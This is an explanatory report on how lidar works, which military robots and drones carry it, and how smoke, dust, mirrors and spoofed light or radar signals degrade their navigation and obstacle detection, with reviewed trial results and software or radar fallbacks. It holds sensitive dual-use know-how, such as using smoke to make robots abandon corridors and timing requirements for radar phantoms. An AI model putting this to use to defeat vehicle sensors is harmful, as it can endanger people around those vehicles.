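# Countermeasures against lidar-guided robots: smoke, mirrors, lasers and what they mean for military autonomy

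## How lidar works, which military machines use it, and how it fails

Lidar (light detection and ranging, or "ladar" in older military texts) measures distance by sending out laser light and timing its reflection. Self-driving cars, warehouse robots and survey aircraft use it to build three-dimensional pictures of their surroundings, and armed forces have begun to put it on trucks, walking robots and drones. Lidar works only if its own light returns to the sensor. Smoke and dust absorb or scatter that light, mirrors send it elsewhere, very dark surfaces reflect hardly any of it, and a second laser can shine its own light into the detector. Some of these countermeasures cost almost nothing. It is harder to judge how well they would work in a war, because most of the controlled tests used cars and research robots, and armies have published few tests of their own.

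### From one pulse to a map

The commonest kind of lidar emits a pulse a few nanoseconds long. The pulse strikes a surface, some of the light scatters back, and a detector registers it. The distance follows from the delay:

R = c × τ ÷ 2

Here c is the speed of light and τ is the time between emission and return. The formula divides by two because the light travels out and back. A wall 100 m away produces a delay of about 670 nanoseconds. A timing error of one nanosecond changes the measured distance by 15 cm, so a sensor accurate to a few centimetres has to time its pulses to a fraction of a nanosecond.

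A lidar can measure the delay τ in three ways, as Guo explains in *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars* (2025). It can time a pulse, or it can send a continuous beam whose brightness rises and falls and compare the phase of the outgoing and returning light. It can also sweep the beam's frequency at a steady rate. The outgoing frequency changes while the reflection travels, so the difference between the outgoing and returning frequencies, divided by the sweep rate, gives the delay. The choice matters for countermeasures because, according to Guo, sunlight and light from other devices can disturb the first two kinds of lidar but not the frequency-swept kind. Pulsed sensors still dominate the market.

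Each pulse measures one distance in one direction, so the sensor has to scan to cover a scene, usually by spinning or by steering the beam with a moving mirror. *Polarisation multiplexing ring-cavity fibre laser for dual-comb generation* (2025) lists the lidars used by the vehicle maker Aurrigo, which scan a full circle up to 20 times a second and reach 100 to 150 m. The Velodyne HDL-64, a larger car sensor with 64 lasers, produces more than a million points a second. Each detected reflection that the sensor turns into a point is a *return*, and all the returns from one scan make a *point cloud*. At 20 turns a second, a truck moving at 10 metres a second covers half a metre during one turn, which slightly smears the point cloud unless software corrects it. Flash lidars avoid this by lighting the whole scene at once, but they have a short range because they spread a limited amount of light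 over every direction.

A robot does two jobs with the point cloud. The first is *localization*, which means estimating its own position by matching the current scan to a map or to earlier scans. If a wall stood 10 m ahead in the last scan and stands 9 m ahead in this one, and everything else has shifted to match, the robot has moved forward a metre. Hecla (2019), in *Light Detection and Ranging (LIDAR)*, a primer for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes how software recovers rotation and movement in this way, and notes that the method appeals to militaries because it needs no GPS, so jamming the satellites' signal does not stop it. Continuously adding up the movement from one scan to the next is called *odometry*, and its errors add up as well. A bias of one centimetre per scan, at 20 scans a second, would put a robot 12 m off after a minute. Matching against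 a stored map removes the accumulated error if the robot can still recognise some of what is on the map.

The other job is obstacle detection, in which software, now often a neural network, looks for clusters of points that rise above the ground and decides whether each is a rock, a vehicle, a person or a bush. Localization uses thousands of points spread over the whole scene and still works when many are lost, whereas detecting a person at 60 m may depend on a dozen.

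Designers rarely rely on lidar alone. *Sensor fusion* combines lidar with radar, cameras or motion sensors in one estimate, so that one sensor can compensate for another. Motion sensors can maintain odometry through a few bad scans. Radar passes through dust that blocks laser light, but it produces a much coarser picture.

### Which military machines carry it

The armed forces had lidar long before the car industry did, mostly in costly, purpose-built systems. Hecla lists the AGM-129 cruise missile, an airborne detector for sea mines, and HALOE, a high-altitude system that mapped Afghanistan for American troops at more than 1,000 square kilometres an hour. The American LOCAAS programme built a small munition that searched for targets with lidar. Cheap sensors have since become available. In 2019 Hecla put the price of a lidar for a self-driving car at $50,000 to $75,000 and a small navigation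 unit at under $10,000, and expected both prices to fall.

Much of the military use of lidar in 2025 and 2026 draws on this civilian industry. *Laser Systems for Object Detection and Three-Dimensional Mapping* (Kalisky, Sokolenko and Hazan, 2026), a review for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, notes that Velodyne and Ouster, two American makers that merged in 2023, supply sensors for cars and also for military robots and reconnaissance vehicles. This overlap is the best reason to take tests on car lidars seriously for military use, but it is a limited one because some military scanners use other lasers and detectors, and a military vehicle may carry sensors that a car does not.

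Cargo trucks are the clearest example among ground vehicles. Oshkosh Corporation's *Using autonomous technology to protect our soldiers* (2022) describes a US Army project in which a line of the company's driverless trucks follows one truck with a crew. The trucks carry both radar and lidar. John Beck, the company's director of unmanned systems, says the radar works through dust, smoke and rain, while the lidar measures the ground surface and nearby objects precisely enough to steer by. The page is good evidence of what equipment Oshkosh fitted, but it is the manufacturer's own account and includes no test results, so it is poor evidence of how well the equipment performs.

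Semi-autonomous ground vehicles are still new in American service. MilitaryLeak's *US Marine Corps Expands Autonomous Fires Capability with Oshkosh Defense* (2026) reports that the first one the US military fielded was ROGUE-Fires, a remotely operated launcher on the chassis of a light tactical truck, and that the Marine Corps placed a further $92 million order for it. China's best-known example is a four-legged robot "wolf" from the state-owned China South Industries Group. Kalisky and colleagues write that it scans its surroundings with lidar, carries weapons and is meant to operate in packs.

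A second group of machines maps places GPS does not reach. In April 2026 Teledyne FLIR Defense (2026), an American maker of drones and robots, certified a lidar called Hovermap for its SkyRanger R70 and SkyRaider R80D drones and its SUGV 325 ground robot. The company intends it for tunnels, city buildings and contaminated sites. On the ground robot, the lidar can be paired with a radiation detector to show where in a building the radiation is high. The certification covers mechanical fit, the electrical interface, software and flight performance, but not how the sensor behaves in smoke, which is likely in a damaged building. On the Russian side, Kalisky and colleagues name AGM Systems, a firm that sells lidar for surveying drones. They say its drones "apparently" map the battlefield in Ukraine. The US Treasury has sanctioned the firm.

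Companies are also marketing lidar as a way to detect drones. Detectors usually listen for a drone's radio link. That method fails against drones that are controlled through an optical fibre or fly themselves, but lidar needs no signal from its target. Geekweek's *LiDAR sprawi, że drony będą bezużyteczne na wojnie?* reported in July 2026 that the Israeli firms Innoviz, which supplies lidar to carmakers, and Regulus planned to track drones with lidar out to about 800 m. CPM Defence Network's *Besserer C-UAV-Schutz dank LIDAR* (2026) describes how Innoviz then showed its sensors at the US Army association's 2026 convention. The American maker AEye claims a range of 1.5 km for a sensor that the Swedish company Swiftstrike wants to build into its counter-drone system, but the two had not named a customer or a date, according to Playtech's *Un nou senzor 3D poate detecta drone fără semnal radio*.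 These are all plans or trade-fair offers, and a drone detection guide that a US Army-led task force issued in March 2026 covers radar, cameras, microphones and radio receivers but not lidar, as summarised in *Army-Led Task Force Issues Guide on Counter-Drone Tech, Privacy Protections* (Edwards, 2026).

Most of the machines that do the killing in Ukraine also lack lidar. The small strike drones there are flown by a pilot who watches live video, and the autonomy that engineers have added uses the same video. Usually, according to the Kyiv Independent, the pilot clicks on a target while the video link still holds, and simple machine-vision software keeps the drone flying at it after jamming cuts the link. The add-on modules that Ukrainian firms sell for this consist of a compact chip with software and sometimes a camera, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities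 for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Russian developers have taken a similar approach. The autopilot of their Tyuvik drone relies on image recognition and a stored map, according to Russian drone experts cited in the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

Even on the ground, Ukraine's robots do not fit Hecla's 2019 claim that all autonomous ground vehicles used lidar to avoid obstacles. One armed model finds soldiers with daylight cameras and a thermal camera that picks out a person at 600 to 700 m, according to United24 Media's *No Hiding for Russian Troops as Ukrainian Ground Drones Gain AI Vision*. Operators drive such robots by radio, and autonomous navigation for them was still in development in 2026, according to the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*. At least one Ukrainian aerial drone does carry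 lidar. NextGen Defense, a trade site, describes a "mother drone", already used in combat, that navigates by cameras and motion sensors and uses lidar to measure distances and improve its aim.

A countermeasure that works only on lidar would matter to driverless convoys, to robots that map buildings and tunnels, and perhaps to the next generation of drone detectors, but it would do nothing against the typical strike drone. Smoke also works against daylight cameras if the cloud is thick enough to hide the target.

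### How much light comes back

Most surfaces, such as concrete, bark, cloth and matt paint, reflect *diffusely*: they scatter light in all directions, whatever angle it arrives from. A small part returns to the sensor, which is enough for a lidar to work. A mirror, a window or still water reflects light at an angle equal to the angle of arrival, so the light misses the sensor unless the surface faces it squarely. Many surfaces reflect in both ways, especially when wet.

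For a diffuse surface, Guo's derivation of the received power goes in steps. A pulse leaves with a certain power. On the way to the surface it crosses a cloud of thickness L, and the share that gets through is exp(−αL). This share is the *transmittance* of the cloud. The number α, the extinction coefficient, says how strongly each metre of cloud absorbs or scatters the light. The surface then reflects a fraction of what arrives, its reflectivity, and spreads it over a half-sphere. A lens at distance R catches a piece of that half-sphere which shrinks with the square of R. On the way back the light crosses the cloud again and loses the same share a second time. Taken together:

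received power ∝ reflectivity × exp(−2αL) ÷ R²

The relation holds for a surface that fills the beam, such as a wall, a vehicle or the ground. Lidar beams widen by roughly a thousandth of the distance, so they are about 10 cm across at 100 m and 80 cm across at 800 m. A thin wire at 100 m or a small drone at 800 m catches only part of the beam. For objects like these, the received power falls with the fourth power of the distance, which is one reason small drones are hard to detect at long range.

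If a lidar can only just detect a surface at 100 m in clear air, a cloud with a transmittance of 10% cuts that range to 10 m. The light crosses the cloud twice, so 10% of 10%, or 1%, is left. The returned power is inversely proportional to the square of the distance, so the sensor has to be ten times closer to make up for the hundredfold loss. In general, the new range is the old range multiplied by the one-way transmittance, provided that the whole cloud still lies between sensor and surface. A cloud that lets half the light through halves the range, and one that lets 1% through cuts 100 m to 1 m.

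Fog usually fills the whole path to the target, so L equals R and the loss grows with every metre. *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)* (Kilic, Hegde and colleagues, 2021) simulates bad weather for self-driving software. It uses this form of the relation and derives the weakest detectable signal from the maximum range on the maker's data sheet. Earlier simulations it reviews used extinction coefficients between 0.001 and 0.1 per metre. A surface just visible at 100 m in clear air would be visible only up to about 91 m at the lower value and about 17 m at the higher.

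A civilian fog test provides a check on this simple formula. In *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (2019), Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter put four car lidars into a French climate chamber that holds fog at a chosen density, and had a person move test panels away from the sensors until the points on them disappeared. With visibility below 40 m, even a panel that reflects 90% of the light vanished well short of 25 m. Meteorological visibility is the distance over which fog removes about 95% of the light, so 40 m corresponds to an extinction coefficient of roughly 0.075 per metre. The data sheet lists a range of 120 m for the Velodyne sensors with a bright target. From these two numbers, the formula predicts a range of about 22 m in the fog, which agrees well with the test. Bijelic and colleagues add that their panels got wet and so reflected partly like mirrors towards the sensor, which means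 that dry panels might have vanished sooner. *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020), which reports other fog tests, also treats a surface's reflectivity as changing with the fog.

This conflicts with Hecla, who rates lidar as robust against smoke and expects it to perform excellently there. They differ partly because Hecla has in mind mapping systems whose designers can choose a wavelength for the conditions, while the fog chamber tests used mass-produced car sensors. But both kinds of lidar lose light on the way to the target and again on the way back, and the chamber tests are the better guide to the sensors that most robots carry.

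More laser power can help a lidar detect objects through a cloud, but in the worked example the sensor would need a hundred times as much to recover its 100 m range. Legal limits on eye exposure cap what a lidar may emit around people. *Hybrid Human-Machine Perception via Adaptive LiDAR for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) explains that this cap and the need for around 20 scans a second together limit what a car sensor can do. Bijelic and colleagues note that car lidars usually operate at the edge of the eye-safety limit already. An army could in principle accept a higher limit, but its own soldiers also walk in front of the sensor. In the chamber, higher power settings helped in dense fog but overloaded the detector in clear air or light fog.

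A longer wavelength helps lidar get through smoke and dust somewhat, mainly because it allows a more powerful laser. Most car lidars use infrared light at 905 nanometres, which the eye focuses on the retina. At 1,550 nanometres the permitted exposure is higher. Some military scanners use lasers of this kind, including one that Neptec designed to penetrate dust and smoke, but they need more expensive lasers and detectors. The wavelength itself matters much less. Bijelic and colleagues cite laboratory measurements in which, once visibility fell below 500 m, fog and smoke weakened light of every wavelength from 600 to 1,500 nanometres about equally.

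### Missing, false and overwritten returns

A pulsed lidar registers a return when its detector's signal rises above a threshold. The threshold must be higher than the background noise, which outdoors comes mainly from sunlight, or the point cloud would fill with false points. In Guo's model, the threshold is five times the noise. Countermeasures can make this detection step fail in three ways.

A *missing return* occurs when the sensor detects no reflection. If thick smoke weakens the light returning from a wall 30 m away to below the detection threshold, the sensor records nothing in that direction, just as it would for empty sky. Software that treats missing returns as free space will steer into the wall, while software that treats them as danger will stop whenever the view is open. Distance measurements also become less accurate for surfaces whose reflections are just above the threshold,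 because the error grows as the signal weakens.

A *false return* is a point that the lidar records where there is no obstacle. In fog, for example, droplets a metre or two from the sensor scatter back enough light to cross the detection threshold, and the point cloud shows an obstacle in empty air. By the inverse-square relation, light scattered at 2 m reaches the detector 2,500 times as strongly as the same amount scattered at 100 m, so a few nearby droplets can return a stronger signal than a distant wall. In the fog chamber, these false returns formed a cloud of points close around the car. *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (2021) models the received signal in two parts, a weakened peak from the solid object and a broad hump from the fog in front of it. If the hump is higher and the sensor keeps only the strongest reflection, it records a false point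 and misses the real object.

Several defences address this, but each has a drawback. Some sensors report the last reflection of a pulse as well as the strongest, because the solid object should lie behind the droplets. In the chamber, the last returns matched the clear-weather scan better but did not extend the maximum range. A detector can also stay switched off for the first moments after each pulse, which removes nearby clutter but also hides any nearby obstacle. The German firm Ibeo adapted a car lidar for combine harvesters, which work in clouds of dust, by changing the lens and using a tinted cover. This version showed less clutter than the ordinary model, but its data sheet listed a maximum range of 120 m instead of 200 m.

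An *overwritten return* occurs when the detector registers outside light as the sensor's own. If a second lidar across the road fires into the first one's lens 200 nanoseconds after the first sends out a pulse, the first records a surface at 30 m. In a sensor that keeps one return per pulse, the stray light also replaces the return from whatever really stood in that direction. In Guo's model, the detector stays open for 4 microseconds after each pulse, long enough for light to reach an object 600 m away and come back, and any light above the threshold in that interval can count as a return. Between two cars, this is an accident that spoils a few points. In *spoofing*, someone deliberately sends light into the lidar so that it records false distances.

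Makers have begun to build in defenses against false pulses. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on the lidars of self-driving cars, lists random pulse timing and pulse "fingerprinting" among the features that separate newer lidars from older ones. Random timing keeps an outsider from predicting when a false pulse would have to arrive. Fingerprinting gives the sensor's own pulses a pattern that the receiver can check for. Both help against foreign light, but neither helps against smoke, which lets too little of the sensor's own light return.

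The effect of a lidar failure depends on what the machine is using the data for. A few false points in the wrong place can make a truck stop but would hardly affect its localization, which averages over the whole scene. A cloud around the vehicle hides the distant walls and trees it uses to fix its position, leaving a shell of nearby points that moves with it. Odometry that matches each shell to the next will show the vehicle as stationary.

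## Smoke and dust: ground robots that lose their position

*AF-RLIO* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that measured how far a robot's estimated position can drift when its odometry has only smoke to track. The team drove a small civilian research robot at about 2 metres a second through an outdoor area where generators were producing dense smoke. The robot carried a 16-laser Velodyne lidar, a forward-facing radar and a motion sensor, and a satellite receiver accurate to a few centimetres recorded its true path. The team then compared that path with the positions that four localization programs calculated.

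| Program | Sensors it combines with the motion sensor | Absolute error (m) | Relative error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAST-LIO2 | lidar | 12.8 | 0.141 |
| RIO | radar | 0.67 | 0.116 |
| LRIO | lidar and radar, always together | 0.63 | 0.115 |
| AF-RLIO | lidar in clear air, radar in smoke | 0.55 | 0.114 |

The absolute error is the typical distance between the calculated position and the true one over the whole drive. The relative error compares the two over one short stretch at a time. The lidar program's relative error is only about a quarter higher than that of the best of the others, but its absolute error is 23 times higher. Because odometry errors add up, a few bad steps leave the calculated position wrong for the rest of the drive. Qian and colleagues write that FAST-LIO2 "immediately failed" in the smoke. The lidar produced reliable points again as the smoke thinned, but by then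 the program had no way to measure how far it had drifted.

The trial used one robot on one drive, and RIO and LRIO are cut-down versions of the team's own system. AF-RLIO can also correct itself with GPS, and the team does not state whether it did so in the smoke. If it did, the three radar results overstate how well a military robot would do when an enemy is jamming its satellite signal. The gap is still too wide for tuning to explain, and unlike most smoke experiments, the trial has an independent record of where the robot was.

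### How a cloud misplaces a robot

Smoke, dust and fog are *obscurants*, airborne materials that absorb or scatter light. The simplest harm they do is to hide what lies behind them. Hadj-Bachir, de Souza and colleagues (*Modelling of LIDAR sensor disturbances by solid airborne particles*, 2021) tested this in a garage for a project with Volvo's autonomous vehicle business, which runs pilot projects in dusty mines. They placed a car 16 m and a truck 40 m from two common lidars and released a cloud of dust 6 m in front of the sensors. Both vehicles stayed visible to the lidars through a thin cloud but disappeared completely behind a dense one.

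The same cloud also adds false points to the lidar data. In the garage, flour, cement and calcium carbonate all scattered light back to the sensors. The reflection was strongest from the side of the cloud facing the lidar and weakened as the team moved the cloud further away. A vehicle's software may mistake that near edge for a solid obstacle, which Hadj-Bachir and colleagues warn could trigger emergency braking.

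The lidar therefore loses walls and gains a bright surface a few metres away, and the odometry has to estimate the robot's movement from the points that remain. *UAVs Beneath the Surface* (Petrlík, Petráček and colleagues, 2022), an account of search drones that a Czech team built for tunnels and caves, describes one common method. The program sorts the points in each scan by the smoothness of their surroundings, keeping the roughest as edges and the smoothest as parts of flat surfaces. It pairs each of these with its nearest counterpart in the previous scan, discards pairs that lie too far apart, and calculates the movement that aligns the rest. A slower second stage corrects the drift by repeating the matching against a growing map, with ten times as many features.

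Smoke has no edges or flat surfaces, so few good features remain, and any that the program finds in the smoke move with it. Suppose smoke drifts to the left at half a metre a second while the robot stands still. If most of the matched points belong to the smoke, the best alignment of two scans shows the robot moving to the right at the same speed. When the smoke clears, the walls appear in the wrong place on the map.

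Motion sensors can cover only short gaps in the lidar data. They measure acceleration, which the program has to add up twice to get a distance, so a constant error in acceleration produces a position error that grows with the square of the time. An uncorrected error of 0.05 metres per second squared, which is ordinary for a cheap sensor, puts the robot's estimated position off by 2.5 m after 10 seconds, 10 m after 20 seconds and 90 m after a minute. A robot moving at 2 metres a second crosses a 20 m cloud in 10 seconds, so the error may be tolerable, but smoke that fills a tunnel lasts much longer.

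Lidar points from smoke can stay in a robot's map after the smoke clears, because the program stores them. Kyuroson, Koval and Nikolakopoulos (2023), in *Efficient Real-time Smoke Filtration with 3D LiDAR for Search and Rescue*, tested a ground robot and a drone in a tunnel in northern Sweden and found that smoke appeared in the map as if it were part of the rock. The robots avoid collisions by treating every nearby point as a force pushing them away and adding up the forces, which became erratic in smoke. In several instances the method also failed to detect real obstacles inside the smoke, which is the more dangerous error for a moving robot.

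### Robots that turned back and robots that got through

Smoke can stop a robot even when its position estimate is exact, as the Subterranean Challenge showed. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran the competition from 2017 to 2021. Teams had an hour to send robots into an unknown underground course and report the positions of objects such as backpacks, phones and mannequins standing in for survivors. In a parallel simulated contest, a cloud of fog appeared whenever a robot came close to certain spots.

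Petrlík and colleagues took second place in the simulated final. Their drones tracked their position well enough in the fog, but fog points filled the detailed map used to plan the next few metres, and the planner, which was strictly required to avoid collisions, found no free path. The team could not reliably filter out the simulated fog, so it programmed the drones to retreat. The software divided the space around the drone into small cubes and counted how many contained points. If the share came near the maximum that the sensor could produce, the software classified the surroundings as fog. The drone then flew back along its recent path, ignoring the obstacles on its map because some of them were fog, and marked the area as closed for all later planning.

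That behaviour makes sense for a rescue team, because a lost drone can't find anyone. In a war, it would give the defender an easy way to close a corridor. A cloud thick enough to set off the retreat would make the drone cross the corridor off its list, even if the cloud hid nothing and didn't confuse the drone's position. It is uncertain how often this would work on real drones, because these were simulated. The simulated fog also scattered its false points evenly through the cloud, whereas Hadj-Bachir and colleagues found real dust brightest at the near edge.

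The physical final also had smoke machines, which started when they sensed movement. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) reports that the winning team's robots met several smoke-filled sections in the deciding run and that the team's localization program, CompSLAM, "successfully penetrated such conditions". CompSLAM does not depend on lidar alone. According to Petrlík and colleagues, it first estimates movement from ordinary or thermal cameras and motion sensors, then uses that estimate as the starting point for matching lidar scans, which limits how far the matching can go wrong. The team was assessing its own program, but it won the competition, and a robot that had lost its position in the smoke could not have scored afterwards, because a report counted only if it placed the object within 5 m of its true position.

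### Radar as the fallback

Automotive radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long, thousands of times longer than a lidar's infrared light and far larger than a smoke particle. These waves pass through smoke almost unaffected, so most recent work on robots in smoke adds a radar.

Designers do not simply replace lidar with radar because radar is usually less precise. The radar that one Chinese team used in 2026 separates objects in distance only if they are about 0.86 m apart, while the team's lidar resolves a centimetre. Qian and colleagues also ran their programs on recordings from road vehicles. On a quiet city route in clear air, the error was 1.80 m for lidar odometry and 9.62 m for radar odometry. In a snowy scene the errors were 2.81 m and 10.95 m, so bad weather alone does not make radar the better choice. In a tunnel, the error was 21.67 m for lidar and 9.10 m for radar, because bare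 tunnel walls look the same from one metre to the next and lack the features lidar odometry needs to measure movement. Using lidar outside the tunnel and radar inside reduced the error to 2.59 m.

The fallback therefore needs a rule for when to switch. AF-RLIO treats the lidar as degraded when usable features stay below 1% of all the points in a scan. Sparse radar points would match badly against a map made of lidar points, so the program builds a small map from radar points alone before it switches to radar. When the air clears, it builds a small lidar map before switching back.

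Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over*, use a learned rule instead of a fixed count. Their group at Luleå University of Technology in Sweden trained a small neural network only on drives through clear air. For each scan, the network receives twelve measurements, including the number of points, how densely they cluster, how bright they are, and how far the lidar's estimate of the robot's position differs from the radar's. It learns to reproduce the normal pattern of these measurements over a hundred scans. In smoke, the pattern changes and the network reproduces it poorly. The robot switches to radar when the error exceeds a limit that 99% of the clear-air training data stayed below. This method doesn't require collecting examples of every kind of smoke beforehand. A separate rule switches the robot to radar if the last lidar scan is more than 1.5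 seconds old, in case the lidar stops delivering scans altogether.

The group needed both rules because the lidar failed in different ways on different drives. On one drive through dense smoke in a real tunnel, the lidar kept producing scans, but they got steadily worse, and its odometry drifted about 18 kilometres from the position estimate the robot had selected. On another drive, the lidar updates stopped and the calculated position froze. On the first drive, the network switched to radar after 78 seconds, 52 seconds before the lidar stopped updating. When the group removed point count and density from the network's inputs, it switched only after 125 seconds, 5 seconds before the updates stopped.

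The group could not directly measure how accurate the robot's position was after the switch, because the tunnel had no satellite signal or other reference. They could only compare the programs with each other. In smoke, the robot's final path was about 1.1 m from the path that radar alone produced. But the robot was using radar for 72% of that drive, so this is mostly a comparison of radar with itself.

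The same difficulty affects the other trials. In *LiDAR Teach, Radar Repeat* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a person steered a robot along a route on a clear day while its lidar recorded the surroundings. The robot later drove the route by itself using only radar, comparing its radar readings with the stored lidar scans. For the smoke test, the team filled a 20 by 20 m area on a 105 m route with dense chemical smoke. The robot completed the route, and its path lies very close to the taught one when the two are plotted together. The paper gives no error figure because the reference system also relied on lidar and did not work in the smoke.

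In clear air, where the team could measure properly, the robot stayed within about 7 cm of the taught path on average over a 1.3 km route, as accurate as using lidar throughout. Three versions that used radar for both teaching and repeating failed in every attempt, and none got further than 381 m. The precise lidar record seems to make the sparse radar data usable. The team trained a neural network to match the two kinds of data using recordings from the same campus, but it also worked on an unfamiliar 4.6 km route, with an average error of 9 cm.

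A supply convoy that runs the same road every day could use this method, recording the road before fighting starts. An assault robot could not, because nobody can first drive it through enemy positions on a clear day. The method also handles only the robot's position. Xiao and colleagues leave obstacle avoidance by radar to future work, so a robot following its route through smoke might still hit a vehicle parked there after the road was recorded.

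The Swedish group compared light and dense smoke in a second study, *Resilient Decentralized Radar-LiDAR-Inertial Odometry in Challenging Subterranean Environments* (Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026). They measured a 26 m route through a tunnel with a tape, then drove a robot with one lidar and six small radars along it once each in clear air, in light smoke and in dense smoke from a theatrical fog machine. The position and map calculated from the lidar got worse as the smoke got thicker. The group's program calculates the robot's position from several combinations of sensors and drops results that stray too far from the rest. In dense smoke it relied on combinations of radars without the lidar, and the calculated path matched the measured route, as far as a tape measure can show.

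The study's error table covers only the drive in clear air, and it shows that adding sensors can make position estimates worse. The group's program had a typical error of 2.17 m, compared with 2.99 m for a conventional program that blends data from all the sensors. One forward radar with a motion sensor did best, at 0.97 m, and all six radars together did worst, at 3.98 m. An error of 2 m is large on a 26 m route. Mukherjee and colleagues reasonably argue that their program is valuable because it can cope when a sensor fails, but the clear-air results cannot show this, and the study gives no comparable figures for the drives in smoke.

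All three trials support Qian and colleagues' conclusion that lidar odometry fails in dense smoke and that radar can keep a robot going. Only the 2025 trial shows how accurately radar tracks the robot's position.

### When the cloud is thin

A study of an electric wheelchair helps to show that not every haze disables a lidar. Chandra, Thareja and George (2026), in *AVD*, tested the chair's lidar, a sensor costing about $90, indoors with various objects placed 0.1 to 1 m in front of it. They took 2,025 scans and counted the forward measurements that gave a valid distance. The count in water mist was 95.9% of the count in clear air, and in airborne dust it was 92.6%. With a thin film over the sensor's window, it fell to 76.6%. No scan lost the forward view entirely.

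These figures are weak evidence of how lidar would perform on a vehicle that needs to see 50 m ahead, because the light had to cross at most about a metre of cloud and come back. In a cloud with an extinction coefficient of 0.1 per metre, which corresponds to a visibility of about 30 m, 82% of the light survives a return trip to an object 1 m away, but only 0.25% survives a return trip to one 30 m away. The count also includes any valid distance, so a reflection from a dust grain would be recorded as a success. Chandra and colleagues call the ratios descriptive, because the objects and distances differed between conditions, and they do not claim that the lidar detected the objects. The result for the film is still relevant, since mud and dust settle on the windows of military vehicles whether or not an enemy is making smoke.

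The garage test is better evidence for the same point, because a lidar there detected a truck at 40 m through thin dust. Dust goes from harmless to blinding abruptly because the losses multiply. A cloud that cuts a lidar's range from 100 m to 50 m cuts it to 25 m at twice the density, and to about 6 m at four times. A dust plume that barely affects a convoy one day can therefore stop it the next, if the ground is drier and the trucks drive closer together.

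### What software can repair

Several defences need no new sensor and only change which reflections the lidar keeps. One is to keep each pulse's last return instead of its strongest, which made scans in the fog chamber more like those taken in clear weather. Otsuki, Emmey and colleagues (2026), in *Autoware in Construction*, compared the options on large driverless dump trucks, which work on building sites full of dust from tyres, engines and falling loads. Nearby dust dominated the point cloud when the lidar kept the strongest return, but the ground and the objects behind the dust showed up better when it kept the last.

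The CERBERUS team suggests the opposite for smoke, keeping only the strongest return. Either method can work, depending on the cloud. In thin smoke, a wall reflects more light than the particles in front of it, so keeping the strongest return removes the smoke. Dense dust close to the sensor reflects more light than the wall, and then only the last return comes from the wall. If the cloud is denser still, the wall's reflection falls below the detection threshold and the last return is dust as well. A robot that has to work in all of these conditions would do best to record both returns and compare them, which doubles the amount of data.

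Dust and smoke reflect weakly, so a program can also delete nearby points that are dimmer than a set limit. Petrlík and colleagues used such a filter on a real drone, whose propellers stir up dust that the tunnel walls send back towards it. On a 154 m flight through the dustiest part of the competition course, the filter removed on average 99% of the false points within 3 m of the sensor, judged against the organisers' exact map of the course. This figure does not measure how many real points the filter deleted along with the dust.

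This second kind of error appeared on the dump trucks. Ground that the lidar saw through dust looked as dim as the dust itself, because the light had weakened on the way there and back. Deleting all the dim points at the start caused errors in calculating where the ground was. Otsuki and colleagues therefore mark the dim points, work out the ground with all points included, and then delete the marked points that stand above it. The brightness limit has to be set separately for each sensor, because two lidars can give quite different brightness values for the same surface, even when both are from the same manufacturer.

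Traffic cones and a mannequin behind the dust stayed bright in these tests, so the filter kept them. Building sites suit this filter because people there want to be seen. A dark object, or one deliberately made to reflect poorly, may be as dim as the dust in front of it, and the filter would delete it too.

Kyuroson and colleagues filter lidar points by their arrangement as well as their brightness. Smoke tends to produce scattered points with few close neighbours, whereas a wall produces a dense sheet. Their program removes dim points, then isolated ones, and smooths what remains. It sets the brightness limit from incoming data, so it adapts to some extent to the kind of smoke. It processed 10 to 20 scans a second on a small computer without a graphics chip, fast enough for robots moving at 1.2 metres a second. With the filter on, the smoke disappeared from the map and the avoidance manoeuvres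 became steadier.

All of these programs sort light that has reached the detector, so they cannot restore reflections that the cloud blocked. In dense smoke, even a perfect filter only replaces a false wall with missing returns, and the robot must still either drive on blind or stop.

Between these two, a vehicle can slow down enough to stop within the distance it still sees. A truck that sees 10 m ahead and brakes at 3 metres per second squared after a half-second delay must stay below about 23 km/h. Smoke that slows a convoy to that speed is useful even if no truck loses its way.

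### Attacking the radar as well

Radar is thus the main answer to smoke, so an opponent would want to defeat it next. The Nevada National Security Site, which belongs to the US Department of Energy, funded a year of work in 2021 on disrupting the sensors of driverless vehicles, including radar. In *Detection and defeat of autonomous system sensors*, Brookley, Taylor and colleagues say they aimed to block a vehicle's path and to guide it to a place of the attacker's choosing. Their slides list radar, ultrasonic sensors, lidar and cameras as possible targets. The results concern radar and ultrasonic sensors.

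The team made a *phantom*, an object that appears where none exists, on an ordinary automotive radar, which measures distance in the same way as a frequency-swept lidar. If a second radar sends the same kind of wave at the right moment, that wave looks like a reflection. The timing is the hard part, because an error of 100 nanoseconds shifts the phantom by 15 m, and a phantom that should stand still wanders if the two radars' clocks drift apart.

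In the laboratory the team solved this by running both radars from shared timing equipment, and the phantom appeared, surrounded by a lot of noise. According to the slide notes, nobody can connect two radars this way in the field, so the team proposes to record the vehicle's own signal, alter it and send it back. The remaining steps were to synchronise without a connection, test with moving sensors and build an outdoor prototype. The project showed that the radar registers a false reflection, but not that anyone can deliver one to a moving truck.

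The team had some success against ultrasonic sensors, which cars use for parking, at distances of up to 12 m. It could make the sensors report an object at their minimum distance, and it could disable a commercial vehicle's parking aid. Placing a false object at a chosen distance was harder than disabling a sensor and worked poorly. The team judged it infeasible in the field because sound reflects off nearby objects, fades quickly, changes with temperature and humidity, and needs a clear line to the sensor.

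A single phantom would probably do little to a robot's radar odometry. Radar points contain many errors, so the programs calculate the robot's speed from many points at once and discard those that do not fit, as Qian and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues both do. Obstacle detection is more exposed because one convincing object is enough to stop a vehicle. Lidar could show that the road is empty in clear air but not in smoke, where the vehicle has to either act on the radar detection or ignore it. Smoke and a working radar phantom used together would therefore have a greater effect than the sum of their separate effects, though none of these trials combined them.

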